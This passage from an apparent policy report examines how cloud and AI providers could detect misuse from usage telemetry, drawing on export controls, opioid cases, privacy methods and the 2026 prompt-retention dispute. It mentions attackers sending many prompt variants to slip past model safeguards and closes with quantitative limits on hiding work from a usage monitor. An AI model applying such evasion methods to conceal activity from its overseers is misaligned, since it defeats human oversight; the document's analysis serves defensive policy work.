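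BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge. A cloud provider receives usage records in the normal course of business, so deleting them to avoid awkward questions would be similar to self-blinding. Not opening customers' files is arguably different, because a provider does not normally see what they contain.

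### BIS's guidance on data centres

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added 11 red flags for sellers of these chips to watch for. Two of them concern buyers that received no such chips before October 2022, or that received some but significantly more afterwards.

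These two signs are weak by themselves because many legitimate buyers would also fit them. Demand for AI chips soared almost everywhere after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Another red flag compares the order with the building. BIS tells sellers to be wary if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips. A server with eight H100 chips draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 servers need

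1,000 × 10 kilowatts = 10 megawatts,

before cooling. If a data centre with a two-megawatt supply orders that many, most of them are probably going somewhere else. This check doesn't depend on the customer's past, and a fast-growing honest company can pass it easily. BIS recommends a written assurance from the data centre, backed by a visit or an independent audit. It also advises extra scrutiny for sites of 10 megawatts or more, which could supply enough computing to train AI models for companies in countries of concern.

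A rental company raises a red flag if it cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. In a separate policy statement, BIS (2025) said that selling chips to a rental company may require a licence if the seller knows the company will train models for a Chinese firm and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS defines a "transfer" within a country as a change in end use or end user, so a change of purpose can require a licence even if the chips stay in the same building.

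The original exporter will probably not notice such a change. Heim and Egan contrast this with cloud computing, where the provider measures use continuously and can cut off access at any time (*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, 2023).

### Tracing goods to Russia

The United States, the European Union and their allies banned exports of many chips to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Exports to some of Russia's neighbours then rose sharply. According to a US government document described by The New York Times, Armenia imported 515 percent more chips and processors from the United States and 212 percent more from the EU in 2022 than in 2021. Armenia sent 97 percent of these products on to Russia.

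Nearly all the imported goods were shipped onward, so they were not computers for the many Russian technology workers who moved to Armenia that year. Measuring import growth alone would not have ruled out that innocent explanation, so comparing imports with onward shipments was much more informative.

Growth figures can also make a small trade look large. Bloomberg reported that Kazakhstan's exports of advanced semiconductors to Russia rose from $12,000 in 2021 to $3.7 million in 2022, or about 300-fold. But that was enough to buy only a small part of the chips Russia needed.

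National totals do not identify a smuggler. Investigators usually have to narrow the search in several steps.

1. Choose the goods. Customs services share a system of six-digit product codes, and the allies listed about 50 codes that matter most to Russia's weapons.
2. Compare each country's trade in those codes with earlier years, and its imports with its exports to Russia.
3. Find the shipments. Customs declarations name the sender and the recipient, and commercial data companies sell some of these records.
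4. Look up the companies. A trader founded in March 2022 with no website and a borrowed address deserves more attention than an established electronics shop.
5. Ask the exporter and the bank for documents, and visit the buyer if possible.
6. Warn other sellers or restrict the company.

BIS can warn about foreign parties before it has enough evidence to list them publicly. *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* explains that BIS sends companies and universities letters naming foreign parties that have supplied destinations of concern but are not on a public screening list. The recipients then check any deals with those parties for red flags.

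BIS also sends officers to check whether goods are where the buyer said they would be, and it completed more than 1,500 of these end-use checks in 2023. In December 2022, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers after successful checks. It moved nine Russian companies to a stricter list because Russia had prevented inspections. An inspector who confirms that a server is in the right place still learns little about what it computes.

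Banks' reports helped show who was paying. In 2022, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to look for signs of evasion. A FinCEN analysis the next year covered 333 reports involving nearly $1 billion in suspicious transactions. Some of the reports described companies in third countries that appeared to be buying on behalf of Russian customers.

This evidence did not stop the trade. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of battlefield goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10 percent below their pre-sanctions level. Traders could set up new companies and use other routes through places such as Hong Kong and Turkey faster than governments could identify them.

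### Drug wholesalers that dismissed the signal

Since the 1970s, US regulations have required drug wholesalers to run a system that detects suspicious orders of controlled drugs and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). Suspicious orders include those of unusual size or frequency and those that deviate substantially from a normal pattern. A cloud provider can test its usage records for the same features.

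Masters Pharmaceutical, a wholesaler in Ohio, had such a system. Its software compared each pharmacy's orders with those of the previous six months and held any that looked unusual. Employees were supposed to contact the pharmacy and investigate. The DEA found that they often failed to report these orders, instead releasing them without a convincing explanation, deleting them, or reducing them to fit the pharmacy's limit. It revoked the company's licence to sell controlled drugs in 2015.

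In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a drug order held by the company's software counted as suspicious unless an investigation removed the suspicion. The software held orders for the same features that the regulation treats as suspicious, so the court rejected the company's argument that a held order was only potentially suspicious until someone investigated it. Reducing a suspicious order did not remove the duty to report it.

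The decision made an unexplained alert a legal problem for the company. The separate duty to run an effective system matters because a rule like that could tempt a company to make its software less sensitive.

A House of Representatives committee described a far larger mismatch in 2018. McKesson, one of the country's biggest wholesalers, had set a monthly threshold of 8,000 pills of hydrocodone, an opioid painkiller. In 2007 it shipped an average of 9,650 a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. That was

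9,650 × 30 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 36 times the threshold.

The pharmacy also served people from outside the town, but this could hardly explain such a quantity. McKesson needed to stop the shipments, and finding the problem did not require a better statistical test.

Wholesalers have argued that they were supplying what doctors prescribed. A federal judge accepted this defence in a West Virginia case in 2022, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in 2025. Overprescribing across a region also weakens peer comparison, because it makes an excessive order look normal.

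The DEA also missed the signal, even though manufacturers and wholesalers reported their opioid sales to it and it could see a pharmacy's purchases from several suppliers at once. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the epidemic and had not used its data well. Its central database of suspicious orders contained reports from only eight of about 1,400 manufacturers and wholesalers, because most sent theirs to local offices.

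A settlement that took effect in 2022 addressed some of these failures. The three largest wholesalers agreed to stricter limits and a shared clearinghouse that would combine their data. In 2023, The New York Times reported that pharmacists were having trouble getting drugs for legitimate patients, including a medicine that treats opioid addiction. The stricter limits had shifted some of the harm caused by errors from people endangered by excessive supply to patients who needed treatment.

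### Customer checks for computing

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for companies that rent out computing. These providers would verify the identity and owners of customers who use enough computing to train the most advanced AI models. They would also record what the computing is for and report customers who match high-risk profiles set by the government.

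The checks would continue after the customer signed up. Egan and Heim say a provider should notice, for example, when a customer buys more computing than its stated project should need, or uses it in a way that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as training a model instead of running one. They acknowledge that a customer's stated plans are hard to verify, and suggest starting with chip-hours, the type of cluster and how its chips are connected.

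Heim and Egan would apply the checks at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent. They estimate that a training run of that size would cost at least $350 million in rented H100 chips at $5 an hour, which implies

$350 million ÷ $5 = 70 million chip-hours.

The warnings would therefore come at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. At 12,000 hours a month, the translation company would take nearly 500 years to reach the threshold. The scheme could identify a developer of very large models but would never detect the company transcribing intercepted calls. Egan and Heim accept that it would also miss smaller models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, because they think monitoring every model would burden companies and produce too much information to be useful.

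Heim and Egan also recommend that the government collect figures every six months on how much computing US providers sell to each region. A sharp rise in small purchases by customers in China could mean that developers there were splitting up large projects, or renting capacity for minor jobs to free their own chips for training. Like the figures for Armenia, these would identify a region to investigate but not a particular customer.

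In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed a wider role for providers. Besides keeping records, providers would help secure AI systems, verify what customers are doing and restrict those who break the rules. They compare providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and can refuse boarding. They would extend the checks to US customers. They also warn that the scheme needs other countries' support, because customers could move to places with weaker oversight.

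The US government proposed part of such a scheme on 29 January 2024. The proposal would have imposed identity checks and reporting duties on US cloud companies and their foreign resellers, according to Rapa and Evans in *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule*. The checks would have covered foreign customers and their owners. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* defines owners as people with substantial control or at least a 25 percent stake. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training of large models that could aid cyberattacks, generally within 15 days of learning about it.

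President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025, before Commerce had finalised the rule, and Commerce has apparently not finalised it since. The identity checks also rested on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and left in place when he revoked the other. Ansari argues that the revoked order showed governments could administer such reporting, but not that the reports would be accurate if companies tried to evade the rules.

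BIS did not regard cloud services as exports, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), so existing controls did not generally stop a Chinese company from renting a chip that it could not buy. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let BIS regulate remote access. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported that the bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July. A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December.

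### The November 2026 rule

BIS did not wait for either bill before issuing an interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on the rule and on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

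The rule regulates the chips in the data centre rather than the cloud service itself. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to

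12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

This is far lower than the earlier proposals' threshold. Heim and Egan estimated that a customer would need about 48,000 H100s to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 60 days. With 760, the same number of operations would take more than ten years. The new threshold also applies to capacity at one time, so a provider can calculate a customer's capacity from the number and type of chips without tracking how long the customer uses them.

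Morrison Foerster notes that the rule covers later changes in use. A data centre that bought its chips to serve local businesses may need a licence if it starts providing computing above the threshold to Chinese companies. Linked data centres count together, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting work between buildings. Centres that already provided computing above the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements are contestable.

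This is probably the closest the law has come to regulating a change of purpose in computing. But the test is how much computing a data centre provides and where its customers have their headquarters, so nobody has to work out what the customers are doing. A provider can find the amount in its own records, and it needs identity checks to identify a customer's parent company.

### What carries over to usage telemetry

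Quantity was most useful as evidence when the item was specific, people knew the normal amount and someone had a duty to act.

| Case | What the quantity measured | Normal amount | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spark gaps | One specialised switch | A handful per hospital | The exporter, before shipping |
| Chips sent to Armenia | Goods under a few customs codes | Imports before the war | Exporters and governments in several countries |
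| Opioids | Pills of a known drug | Orders from comparable pharmacies | The wholesaler |
| General cloud computing | Chip-hours for almost any task | Varies greatly between customers | Usually nobody |

The opioid case met all three conditions, and the controls still failed for years. Wholesalers earned money from the orders they were supposed to question, and the DEA did not enforce the duty consistently. Giving cloud providers a similar duty would probably achieve little unless someone checked how they handled their alerts. An auditor could do this without seeing customer content, by sampling alerts and asking what explanation the provider had accepted for each.

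Most cloud services have a wider range of uses than a drug like hydrocodone. A wholesaler can estimate how much hydrocodone a town needs, but nobody can make a similar estimate for GPU-hours. With a managed service such as speech transcription, the provider can at least compare similar customers. If one translation company transcribed 36 times as much speech as its largest competitor, the provider would have good reason to ask why. But the provider has to know what business each customer is in, because film companies and call centres legitimately transcribe enormous amounts of speech.

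Export investigators can also compare customs records from two countries, which use shared product codes and may describe the same shipment. Cloud providers have no comparable records linking a customer's computing at one provider to its computing at another. Regional totals like those that Heim and Egan propose would help governments notice a shift, but finding out who was responsible would still require customer records from several providers.

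A government can create the duty to act more easily than the other two conditions. The November 2026 rule creates that duty for large amounts of computing supplied to companies from certain countries. No general US rule yet requires a cloud provider to explain a sudden jump in a domestic customer's use of transcription or storage.

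## Does leaving content unread protect the customer's privacy?

Microsoft investigated the Israeli ministry without opening its files, citing its privacy commitments to customers. There are fairly strong reasons to work this way. If a monitor uses only the translation company's GPU-hours, the provider's staff can't read the witness statements and medical letters that clients send for translation. A thief who copied the monitor's database would get only usage figures. Customers also expect a provider to measure their usage, since it has to bill them.

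Governments have defended the mass collection of phone and email records in much the same way, arguing that collecting metadata, such as the time and length of a call, is less invasive than collecting what the callers said. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* calls this argument at least partly flawed, because software can work out sensitive facts from patterns in metadata and because people use the word "metadata" rather loosely.

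### What telephone records revealed

The best-known test of the argument is a Stanford University study, *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016). In it, 823 volunteers installed an Android app that logged the phone numbers, times and lengths of their calls and texts, but none of the words. The volunteers also shared information from Facebook, which the researchers used to check the guesses they made from the logs.

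The researchers looked up the numbers in public sources such as Yelp, Google Places and Facebook. According to The Daily Dot, they could identify "the overwhelming majority" of the volunteers from supposedly anonymous records.

The calls also exposed private matters. One volunteer had a long call with a cardiology practice, spoke to a medical laboratory, and called the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. The researchers concluded that this person had a heart rhythm disorder and later confirmed it. An earlier account of the project by Stanford CIS (2014) mentions calls to Planned Parenthood clinics, drug companies' hotlines and specialist gun shops. All the volunteers knew the app was recording their calls.

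Phone records also connect people who have nothing to do with each other, because many of them call the same businesses. According to Stanford News (2016), the US government had limited its searches to two steps from a suspect's number instead of three to include fewer people. A cloud provider would face the same problem if it investigated every account that shared a card or network address with a suspicious one, and then every account linked to those.

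The researchers called their dataset "small and unrepresentative" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2016). Their study shows that metadata can be very sensitive, but usage totals are probably less sensitive than call logs. The call to the cardiology practice was revealing because the number belonged to cardiologists, whereas a total of 12,000 GPU-hours doesn't identify anyone the translation company deals with. The closest equivalents to call logs in a cloud provider's records are the names of services, sign-in addresses and network destinations.

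### What usage can reveal about a company

A provider can often estimate a customer's income from its usage. Suppose the translation company advertises a price of 2 cents a word, and its API records show 65 million output tokens in a month. At 1.3 tokens a word, that is about 50 million words, so its revenue is roughly

50,000,000 × $0.02 = $1 million.

If a translation company's token use fell by 40 percent over three months, the provider might know that the company was in trouble before its bank did. A revenue estimate based on token use could be wrong, because the company may give discounts or translate each document twice, but a falling trend would still be informative.

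Usage data can also reveal a planned launch. If the company starts sending small test batches from Japan and asks for a much larger quota there from 1 March, the provider can guess the country and the date. The name of a service, such as medical transcription, may reveal health-related work. If a therapist transcribes every session, a 50-minute recording each Tuesday at three o'clock shows when one patient has an appointment.

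These inferences matter more when the provider competes with its customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell machine translation, so each could use its cloud records to learn how fast a rival translation service was growing. In a similar competition case, the European Commission accused Amazon in 2020 of using non-public figures on independent sellers' orders and revenue to guide its own retail business. Amazon disputed this, but in 2022 it made a binding commitment not to use such data to compete with those sellers.

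More detailed measurements reveal more about a customer, even if the provider never reads content. A GPU's sensor readings can show what type of model a customer is training, and the timing of encrypted traffic can give clues to the topic of a conversation. A promise not to read content therefore falls far short of complete privacy.

### Collecting less and deleting it sooner

The simplest protection is to keep fewer records. Storing token counts by the day instead of by the minute reduces a year's data from 525,600 figures to 365 and removes the detail that shows when a customer's staff start work, take lunch and go home.

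Daily totals are enough for the cumulative-sum test. To update it, the provider has to keep only the running sum and a few figures that describe the customer's normal usage, so it could delete each day's total after adding it to the sum. But then nobody could check an alert against the original records, and an honest customer would have less evidence to challenge it with.

A compromise is to keep the details briefly and the totals for longer:

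1. Keep figures by the minute for a week, to investigate stolen keys.
2. Add them up into daily totals and delete the originals.
3. Keep the daily totals for 90 days, which covers the usual test and an inquiry.
4. Keep monthly totals for two years, to catch slow growth and allow for seasonal work.
5. Preserve the records behind an open case until it ends, and then delete them.

The provider can also record usage in broad ranges, such as 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, instead of exact figures. It would still notice the translation company's jump from 1,000 to 12,000, but it would miss many smaller changes.

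Combining customers' data hides each customer only if the group is large and varied enough. In 2018 observers noticed that a global map of exercise routes from the fitness app Strava showed the outlines of military bases. The map combined many people's activity, but in some remote places nearly all the users were soldiers. A total for "drug companies in Iceland" could similarly describe a single customer. Even with a large group, someone who knows the total for 50 companies and the total for 49 of them can subtract to find the remaining company's usage.

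Another option is to restrict the questions people can ask. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that stores a person's metadata under that person's control. Its SafeAnswers method runs an outside company's question against the stored records and returns only the answer. An investigator at a cloud provider could ask "Has this customer's use of transcription doubled since March?" and get a yes or no without seeing the rest of the account. The provider would have to limit the number of questions, since someone could reconstruct most of the records from the answers to a hundred narrow ones.

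### Analysis inside protected hardware

Some processors support confidential computing, which means they can run a program in a sealed area of memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A provider could use this to analyse telemetry, or even content.

1. The provider publishes the monitoring program, or lets an auditor inspect it.
2. The processor loads the program into protected memory and calculates a fingerprint of its code.
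3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This step is called remote attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
5. If they match, the customer's software releases the key that decrypts the data.
6. The program analyses the data and sends out only what its code allows, such as "unusual growth, high severity".

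The customer then doesn't have to rely only on the provider's promise about which program is running. But it still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approved the program, and it has to recheck the program after every update. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists updates, incidents and appeals among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because someone has to judge whether an alert was right, possibly without seeing the data that caused it.

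The hardware has weaknesses too. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a cloud provider always has.

Protected hardware also hides less about usage than about content. If the translation company runs its own work in protected memory, the provider can't read the documents but still knows how many chips the company rented and for how long. To hide usage records from staff, the provider would have to move its metering and analysis into protected hardware too, and whoever billed the company would still learn roughly how much it had used.

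### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one customer from a published statistic. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues proposed it in 2006. The method adds random noise to the result. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one customer's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results R,

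Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

Under ε-differential privacy, changing one customer's records can multiply the chance of any result by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but needs more noise.

Suppose a provider wants to publish how many translation companies use speech-to-text. The true number is 41 if it includes the company in this example, and 40 if it doesn't. The provider chooses an ε of 0.69, so that e<sup>ε</sup> is 2, and adds noise with a standard deviation of about two companies. It publishes 43. That result is twice as likely if the true number is 41 as if it is 40. A rival that already knew about the other 40 companies, and thought there was a 10 percent chance that this one used speech-to-text, could raise its estimate only to

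(0.10 × 2) ÷ (0.10 × 2 + 0.90) ≈ 18 percent.

The method works well for large totals. If 100,000 customers use an average of 1,000 GPU-hours a month, and none uses more than 12,000, the same protection requires noise with a standard deviation of about 24,500 hours. That is about 0.02 percent of the 100 million hours used in total, but about twice the most that any one customer could have used.

Repeated reports weaken the protection, because someone can average out the noise. After 12 monthly reports with the same settings, the limit on how much the odds can change rises from a factor of 2 to as much as 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096. A provider therefore has to decide in advance how much privacy loss to allow over a year and divide that among its reports.

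### Why an alert conflicts with it

Differential privacy, by definition, makes a result nearly independent of any one customer's records. This conflicts severely with an alert about the translation company, which has to depend heavily on that company's records.

With e<sup>ε</sup> at 2, legitimate customers can go unflagged at most twice as often as harmful ones. If the monitor flags 90 percent of harmful customers, it misses 10 percent, so it can leave at most 20 percent of legitimate customers unflagged and must flag at least 80 percent. If it flagged only 1 percent of legitimate customers, it could flag at most 2 percent of harmful ones.

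A detector that catches 90 percent of customers whose purpose has changed, while flagging only 1 percent of those whose purpose hasn't, would need an e<sup>ε</sup> of at least 90. A rival who thought there was a 10 percent chance that a customer's purpose had changed could then become 91 percent sure after seeing a single result, so the customer would have little protection left.

A provider can protect the people behind a customer's usage instead of the customer itself. In 2018, Cummings and colleagues developed change-detection methods that hide any single record in a series. Suppose a company has 5,000 users, each of whom can account for at most two of its roughly 10,000 GPU-hours a day. To keep e<sup>ε</sup> at 2 for each user across 30 daily reports, the provider needs to add noise with a standard deviation of about 120 hours a day. If the company's usage normally varies by 1,000 hours,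 the noise barely affects the test. The provider can notice a jump in the company's usage without learning much about any one user, but this doesn't protect the company's privacy.

In 2016 Kearns, Roth and colleagues designed a search of social networks that protects the privacy only of people who are not legitimate targets. It adds noise when it chooses whom to examine next, so that the published list of targets reveals little about anyone else. The search still has to examine some of the people it protects to find out whether they are targets, and the investigators learn about them. The same approach could limit what outsiders learn when a cloud company suspends a customer, but it wouldn't spare an honest customer from the inquiry.

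Asif and colleagues proposed a related idea in 2019, which protects ordinary records while allowing clear outliers to be found. But an honest business that is growing fast is also an outlier, so it would lose that protection as well as set off false alerts.

A provider can reduce the conflict by splitting the work into two steps. It could first use differential privacy to calculate what is normal for translation companies, so that an account manager who sees this baseline can't work out a competitor's figures. It could then compare each customer with the baseline in a restricted system that releases only alerts. An alert still singles out a customer, and only limits on who sees it and how they may use it can protect that customer.

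### The 2026 dispute over keeping prompts

AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing about a more intrusive kind of monitoring. On 9 June, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days when customers used its most capable models, including those who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards.

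Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could read them if, for instance, automated systems flagged something, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Many businesses still objected. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and a risk to its business, according to a company report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*.

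OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The system examines related interactions together while the prompts and answers stay in storage that the customer controls. An OpenAI official gave Axios the example of someone asking about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI began introducing the system on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consultancy Convective.

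On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also lets customers store the data themselves. In the meantime, Anthropic restored zero data retention for eligible customers on two of the affected models. The new system was in public beta by 24 November, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
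|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic, or the cloud company for some routes | The customer, in its own cloud storage | The customer, in its own cloud storage, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The company storing the data, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer can add a key, without which OpenAI's key is useless | The customer, if it chooses |
| What software analyses | Prompts and answers from up to 30 days | Each interaction, then related interactions together | Prompts and answers in a rolling window of traffic |
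| Who receives the alert | Anthropic's safety systems and, in some cases, approved reviewers | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |

The storage arrangements differ less from the 30-day rule than they seem to. Convective reports that OpenAI's software encrypts interactions flagged by a classifier or selected by a sampling rule, then writes them to the customer's storage for 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner, and OpenAI keeps an index of where they are. Anthropic has not published the length of its rolling window. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this makes it hard to judge what an attacker could hide by spreading requests out over time.

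Both companies had to explain how software could analyse content that they said their staff could not see. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found this unclear in early September. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper that month, and its documentation now refers readers to an appendix of that paper, so the paper appears to exist.

Under the same documentation, OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models after giving written notice. It may then store the content encrypted on its own systems, without human review unless the law requires it. If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may also keep flagged content and let staff read it. Under every arrangement, human reviewers check images that software flags as possible child sexual abuse.

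Sending alerts to the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose access key had been stolen would want to know at once. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how Anthropic's system creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers, for the customer's security team. But if the translation company had itself decided to transcribe intercepted calls, its own staff would receive the warning. OpenAI is better placed to act in that situation because it learns the category and severity and can decide whether to enforce its rules.

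A provider that leaves content unread may still struggle to check whether an alert is right. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), thinks verifying misuse will be harder than detecting it, and says the arrangement shifts the investigating to the customer. The customer can choose to share evidence with OpenAI when it appeals, but a guilty customer has a strong reason to withhold it.

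Both systems analyse content automatically and limit who sees it, which suggests their makers do not think usage telemetry alone is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI already had token counts, request times and account records for customers with zero data retention. If this data had been sufficient, Anthropic would have had little reason to impose a rule it expected customers to dislike.

The inference has limits. Both companies are looking mainly for dangerous requests, such as help with cyberattacks, and a single such request may barely change a customer's usage. They can also analyse prompts fairly easily because the prompts already pass through their machines. A company that rents out bare GPUs doesn't have that option, so telemetry may be the best evidence it can get.

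### What contracts and the law allow

Contracts usually protect content much more strictly than usage records. OpenAI's zero data retention covers customer content. Its promise to store data in a chosen region does not cover "system data", so a German customer's token counts may leave Europe even if its prompts do not. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" includes metadata, telemetry and safety signals. A customer concerned about its telemetry should also ask for a clause barring the provider's sales and product teams from using it.

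The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about identifiable people. The translation company's monthly GPU total is normally information about a business, so the regulation doesn't cover it. A log of when each employee signed in is personal data, and so is the usage of a translator who works alone. Records without names can be personal data too. *Semantic alignment of the German Human Genome-Phenome Archive metadata model* gives the example of a 24-year-old man with breast cancer who belongs to a minority group, a combination so rare that it could identify him.

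Where the GDPR applies, a provider can generally use telemetry to prevent fraud and secure its network, because both count as legitimate interests under the regulation. The provider must still collect no more data than it needs, delete the data when it is no longer necessary, and avoid reusing it for incompatible purposes. The regulation also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person. Automatically suspending a freelance translator's account after an alert could fall under that rule, while suspending a large company's probably would not.

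The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public from disclosing customers' content. It lets them give non-content records to almost anyone except a government. A US cloud provider could therefore sell the translation company's usage history to a competitor without breaking this law, although it might break its contract or a state privacy law.

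The provider generally may not volunteer those records to the government. Exceptions include the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, and disclosures needed to protect the provider's rights or property. Regularly sending the government a list of heavy GPU users, like the lists of electricity customers that police received in Sacramento, would probably be unlawful unless an exception applied. The proposed Cloud Security Act could loosen this restriction by permitting voluntary reports of suspected misuse.

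The government can also demand the records. It can use a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, to get a customer's name, payment details, session times and the types of service used. These details could reveal that the translation company had started buying speech-to-text. Investigators generally need a court order to get more detailed usage records, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. To get content, they normally need a warrant based on probable cause. Since 2018, the CLOUD Act has allowed these demands to cover data that a US provider stores abroad.

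EU rules introduced in August 2026 distinguish less sharply between usage records and content. They let authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over electronic evidence. A prosecutor can request basic subscriber details for any crime. An order for traffic data, which includes the time, duration and size of communications, generally requires a judge's approval and a crime with a maximum sentence of at least three years, as does an order for content. The EU's Data Act gives some protection to non-personal business records by requiring cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining them in ways that conflict with European law.

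## How much can a customer hide, and at what cost?

A customer that knows its provider watches usage can try to keep harmful work from standing out, broadly by going slowly, spreading the work over several accounts or providers, or blending it with ordinary work. Each approach has drawbacks for the customer and can hide only so much.

### The square-root limit

Take the larger customer that averages 10,000 GPU-hours a day, with a standard deviation of 1,000 after the provider has allowed for weekends. An extra 200 hours on one day disappears in the ordinary variation. Over many days the extra hours add up, while busy and quiet days partly cancel out. If each day's usage is independent of the others, the standard deviation of the total over n days is

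1,000 × √n GPU-hours.

Suppose the provider raises an alert when the total is more than two standard deviations above what it expects. The extra usage that just reaches this limit is

2 × 1,000 × √n GPU-hours.

| Days | Extra GPU-hours at the limit | Extra per day | Share of normal usage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10,000 | 400 | 4 percent |
| 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 2 percent |
| 400 | 40,000 | 100 | 1 percent |
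| 1,600 | 80,000 | 50 | 0.5 percent |

A customer that waits four times as long can hide only twice as much, so the amount it can hide each day halves.

A customer that added exactly the limit of 20,000 hours in 100 days would still set off the alert about half the time, because its legitimate usage is as likely to be above average as below. To reduce that chance to 10 percent, it could add no more than about 7,200 hours.

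The general result is the square-root law of covert communication, which *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved for radio. The number of bits a sender can hide from a watcher in background noise grows only with the square root of the number of times she uses the channel. If she tries to send more, then in the long run either the watcher is almost certain to detect her or the recipient can't read the message reliably.

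Their strict standard for hiding requires Willie's chance of a false alarm and his chance of missing a real message to add up to nearly 1, the sum he would get by guessing. If the sum had to be at least 0.95, a customer that added the same amount every day could hide only about 1,250 GPU-hours in 100 days.

*Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (Jiang, Nain and Towsley, 2020) applied the idea to computing. Alice slips jobs onto a server that Willie uses, and Willie can observe only the times at which his own jobs arrive and finish. With the strategy studied, the number of jobs she can hide grows with the square root of the number of busy periods, provided her jobs average less than twice the length of his. If hers are four times as long, it grows only with the fourth root. The paper also cites a related model in which Willie knows the length of each busy period. Alice can then hide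 only a limited number of jobs, however long she continues. A provider may therefore gain as much from choosing the right measurement as from watching for longer.

### When the limit fails

The calculation assumes that the provider knows the customer's normal average exactly. If its estimate is 250 hours a day too high, the customer can add 250 hours every day and still look normal. This adds up to 100,000 hours in 400 days, and the total grows in proportion to time. A baseline that follows slow drift has the same weakness.

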